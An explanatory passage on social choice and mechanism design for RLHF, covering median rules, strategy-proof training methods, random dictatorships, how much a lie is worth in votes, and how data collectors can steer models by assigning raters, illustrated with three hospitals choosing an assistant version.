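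One way around the theorem is to allow only single-peaked preferences, which fit a left-right scale, as the hospitals' do. The provider can then use the median rule, which picks Permissive. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains why lying doesn't help. A voter left of the median can report a point further left, which changes nothing, or a point right of the median, which can only move the result further from their own preference.

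The median does not depend on how much each hospital cares. Permissive wins even though it is worth 95 in total and Balanced is worth 105, because North has only one vote, which does not reflect the size of its loss of 40. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a provider can add fixed ballots of its own without giving anyone a reason to lie. Adding two ballots for Balanced makes the count one for Cautious, two for Balanced and two for Permissive, so the median is Balanced. Neither extreme can win unless all three hospitals choose it. But the provider must fix its ballots before it sees any reports, and Balanced would win here even if North barely cared.

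*Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes that median rules stop being strategy-proof when preferences needn't be single-peaked. Suppose North wants Balanced and East wants Permissive. South likes Cautious best and Balanced least, because its staff could never predict which questions Balanced would refer to them. The median is Balanced if South reports honestly, so South does better by claiming to want Permissive, which makes Permissive the median.

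### The cost of strategy-proof training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues apply this theory to annotators who want to influence the finished model. Each response has $d$ known features, such as accuracy or warmth. Each annotator has a private weight for each feature and values a response by the weighted sum of its features. Annotators compare preset pairs of responses and can lie by answering as if they had different weights.

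Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on accuracy and zero on warmth. A method that maximises total value across the two annotators picks A, which has a total of 1 compared with 0.75 for B. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, the method picks B. Her value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other annotator's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off annotator.

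A single liar can do almost unlimited damage in the worst case. Suppose ten annotators each value A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. B also contains many bullet points, which no annotator cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to love bullet points so much that B is worth 11 to him, B wins and the total value falls from 10 to 0.01. This can happen only if the method lets one person report a stronger preference than the other ten combined. Normalising everyone's scores, as the RLHF game does, would limit the damage but not remove the reason to lie.

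Strategy-proofness also limits the total value a method can guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategy-proof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the highest possible total value in the worst case, however much data it has.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response, and each voter becomes an annotator who values their first choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and every other response at almost 0. A strategy-proof training method would give a strategy-proof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either be a dictatorship or allow at most two candidates to ever win.

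Both kinds of rule can do badly. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, and everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last. The dictator's favourite is worth about 1 in total, while the second choice is worth nearly $k$. A rule limited to two candidates does even worse if neither is anyone's top choice.

Choosing by lottery doesn't remove the bound. Gibbard later showed that a strategy-proof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options. Suppose the annotators all have different favourites but the same second choice. No dictator would pick that second choice, and with enough options, a rule limited to two of them will almost never include it.

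When no value is negative, picking one of the $k$ annotators at random and choosing their favourite model achieves at least $1/k$ of the best total on average. This is because each annotator gets their favourite with probability $1/k$, and no model's total value can exceed the sum of the values annotators place on their own favourites. For the three hospitals, this lower bound is 35, but a random dictator achieves an average of 86.7.

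### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting which models are possible. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from their comparisons, by finding the weights that make their answers most likely.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, large enough to contain the annotator's reported weights with high probability.
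3. Take one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and find the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination.
4. Score each candidate model by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

With unlimited data, the confidence sets shrink to single points and honesty is exactly optimal. The proof assumes that the average feature values of the possible models form a box, so the provider can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model then has the highest possible value for every feature with a positive median weight and the lowest possible value for every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of each median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Someone who wants more warmth therefore gains nothing by exaggerating how much they want it.

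Real features often conflict. For example, an assistant can't refer almost every question to a clinician and also answer most of them itself. Suppose the provider must choose between an accurate model and a warm one, and three annotators have the following weights.

| | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 5 | 4 |
| Second annotator | 2 | 6 |
| Third annotator | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 4 |

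The warm model wins, although the first annotator prefers the accurate one. If she reports a weight of zero for warmth, its median falls to 2 and the accurate model wins. Without the box, the sizes of the weights matter again, and so does exaggeration.

With limited data, honesty is only approximately optimal, because estimation errors can change the medians. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the most annotator $i$ can gain by lying is

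$$c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator and $c$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is larger when annotator $i$'s comparisons reveal less about some of the possible models. If everyone is honest, the loss in average value compared with the best model is at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

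where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best model. The estimation error in the last term grows with the number of annotators. If that number doubles, each annotator must answer about four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same.

The other term is supposed to shrink as more people take part, because the median of their weights approaches the average. Kleine Buening and colleagues state this for a class of distributions that includes lopsided ones, but it is false for those. Suppose 60 percent of annotators gain 1 from more of some feature and 40 percent lose 2. The average effect is a loss of 0.2, but in a large group the median will favour more of the feature. The claim holds when preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, but fails in cases like North's, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority.

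### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues start from what a model does after deployment. They treat its work as a series of queries, each a choice between two responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference in features between the responses to query $z$, and $P(z)$ the probability that the model picks the first response. The model's impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(P(z) - \tfrac{1}{2})\big]$$

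This is a list of how much of each feature the model delivers, compared with tossing a coin on every query. For example, if the first response is two points more accurate and the model picks it 75 percent of the time, the query adds 0.5 to the model's impact on accuracy. A person's benefit from the model is the sum of these impacts, weighted by how much they care about each feature.

As with VCG, a strategy-proof rule must give each participant the best item on a menu that their own report can't change, but here the items are impacts and have no prices. One such rule is to hold a vote on every query. The provider uses each participant's reported weights to work out which response they would prefer, and counts that as their vote. It can then follow the majority or use any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely.

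Honesty is a dominant strategy because each vote affects only one query, and a participant's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each query. The strength of a preference has no effect, so participants gain nothing by exaggerating. But this model doesn't fit a hospital that wants the assistant to refer either all questions about chest pain or none, because how the hospital wants one question handled depends on what happens to the others.

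In the special case of a random dictatorship, the provider draws a participant for each query, with probabilities fixed in advance, and gives the response that this person would prefer. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that chooses its responses partly at random can have the same average impact, either exactly or as closely as the provider likes. The provider therefore doesn't have to run the lottery or keep a separate model for each person.

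Ordinary RLHF is close to this. If the training queries match those seen after deployment, a model trained on everyone's pooled answers has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking an annotator at random and copying their choice. This is strategy-proof if annotators always pick the response they prefer. If they waver between responses they value almost equally, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, they can gain by being more decisive. For example, someone who would pick A 60 percent of the time has more influence if she picks it every time. This is hardly a lie in the everyday sense, and annotators might do it without thinking strategically.

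People have a reason to exaggerate under the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues show to be manipulable, because those methods estimate how strongly each person feels. Pooling everyone's choices largely removes that reason but lowers total value. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated this loss from real choices in four datasets, using a random dictatorship in which everyone had an equal chance of being the dictator. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query.

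| Choices about | Loss compared with the highest total value | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Responses from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss was larger where people disagreed more, and in theory it has no limit. Suppose one response benefits nine people by 1 each and harms a tenth person by 10, while the alternative does the reverse. A random dictator picks the first response 90 percent of the time, for an average total benefit of −0.8. The better response gives 1, and a coin toss between the two averages 0.

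These percentages depend on comparing how much different people care. The researchers inferred how much each person cared from their choices, so someone who answered consistently counted as caring more than someone who wavered. The estimates for the trolley problems are the least reliable, because the fitted preferences correctly predicted only about 60 percent of the choices held back for testing. The food study had only 19 participants.

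### The three hospitals without payments

This table compares the rules when every hospital reports honestly. The figures for VCG are net of North's payment, and those for the random dictator are averages.

| Rule | Version chosen | North | East | South | Total for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total value, with full information | Balanced | 40 | 35 | 30 | 105 |
| VCG | Balanced | 10 | 35 | 30 | 75 |
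| Median favourite | Permissive | 0 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Random dictator | Cautious (1/3) or Permissive (2/3) | 20 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 86.7 |

VCG chooses the best version, but the hospitals keep less of the benefit than under either rule without payments, because the provider receives 30 in payments. North would prefer a random dictatorship to VCG even though it would get its way only a third of the time.

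Budgets and wealth no longer matter under the median or the random dictator. Artificial credits also remove the influence of wealth, but participants still have a budget to manage. In the earlier example of the clinic and the firm, a coin toss between their favourites would produce 70 units of wellbeing on average, compared with 50 under VCG.

Risk aversion doesn't give anyone a reason to lie under a random dictatorship. If the provider draws North, North gets its favourite by reporting honestly, and otherwise its report has no effect. But the lottery can be very unpleasant for a risk-averse hospital. If North's utility is the square root of its benefit, a one in three chance of 60 is worth only as much to North as a certain 6.7. Drawing a new hospital for each patient's question would remove most of this risk, because North would get its favourite on about a third of the questions.

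Shared information remains a problem under either rule. If North has safety data that could turn East and South against Permissive, it gains by exaggerating the danger.

Like median voting, a random dictatorship that collects everyone's reports before the draw is not obviously strategy-proof. If the provider draws another hospital, a hospital could get its worst version after reporting honestly, or its favourite after lying. The provider can avoid this by drawing a hospital first and asking only that hospital to pick from a list. The other two hospitals also don't have to work out what they want.

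Coordinated lies can even help everyone. Suppose North and East agree that each will name Balanced if drawn. North's average benefit rises from 20 to 26.7, East's from 33.3 to 40 and South's from 33.3 to 35, so the total rises to 101.7. But the agreement depends on trust, because whichever of the two is drawn would do better by naming its real favourite.

Stakeholders can still gain influence by using false names, and without payments there is no charge for doing so. If North registers under three names, its three ballots for Cautious outvote the two for Permissive, and its benefit under the median rule rises from 0 to 60. Under a random dictatorship, the three names raise North's chance of being drawn from one in three to three in five, which raises its average benefit from 20 to 36. VCG can also reward false names, but a stakeholder that miscalculates can end up paying a large amount.

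### How many votes a lie is worth

*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares lying with gaining extra votes. It studies how many honest copies of a voter's ballot would always be enough to give that voter a result at least as good as their best lie. This number depends on the voting rule, the number of options $m$ and the number of voters $n$.

- Under the Borda count, it is $m - 2$.
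- Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, it is about half of $n$.
- Under instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, it is $n - 1$.

With three versions of the assistant, a stakeholder who lies under the Borda count therefore gains no more than it would from a second honest vote. In the earlier example, North's lie gave it 20 on average. If North had instead registered twice and ranked the versions honestly both times, all three would have tied at 4 points, and a random tie-break would have given North 33 on average.

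Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters equally and lets every option win can guarantee a number below $m - 2$ for electorates of every size. This bound measures how far such rules must fall short of strategy-proofness when voters can have any preferences. The Borda count is the best such rule when there are few options and many voters. But a language model can produce practically endless responses, so $m$ may be far larger than the number of annotators, and the Borda count then loses its advantage.

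Developers may also weaken this protection when they process the data. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's choice. Under ideal conditions, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Berker and colleagues show that under rules that depend only on which response wins each of these votes, a lie can be worth at least $n - 2$ extra votes.

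### Steering a model with honest answers

Even if everyone is honest, whoever collects the answers can influence the result, for example by changing which responses people compare. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of a response can change its reward under the Borda count. Suppose the provider adds two slightly worse copies of Balanced to the hospitals' list, and each hospital ranks all five versions honestly. Balanced now gets 9 points and Permissive 8, so Balanced wins instead of Permissive.

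Another way is to choose who judges what. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives an example in which Alice is stricter than Bob about health, Bob is stricter about politics, and each has time to judge one response. If Alice judges the health response and Bob the political one, both responses are more likely to be labelled unsafe than if they swap. An audit that only counts how many judgments each person made would not reveal the difference.

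Liu and colleagues tested this with existing human judgments. In one dataset, 104 people had rated the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers used some of the ratings to predict who would be strict about what, then assigned three people to each training item. They kept everyone's workload and the gender mix on each item the same. The assignments determined which of the unaltered ratings the model learned from.

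In one split of the data, assignments that ignored past ratings produced a model that flagged 16 percent of new items as unsafe. Assignments chosen to raise that figure produced one that flagged 72 percent. The effect was usually much smaller. In another split, the share rose from zero to 5 percent. In two experiments on a larger dataset, it rose by about 9 and 6 percentage points, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. The researchers could also steer ratings of road hazards in videos by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale in either direction.

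Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because it only ensures that participants gain nothing by lying. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, pooled RLHF with decisive annotators remains strategy-proof even if different people label different queries. The collector can therefore choose whose honest opinion settles each query.

Liu and colleagues partly remedied the problem in the video experiment by fixing some of the assignments in advance, using a public rule that did not depend on people's judgments. This brought the models steered upwards and downwards closer together without reducing anyone's participation. With only three hospitals, the provider could ask all of them to judge every question. That would leave no assignments to manipulate, but it would take more staff time, and the provider would still choose the questions.
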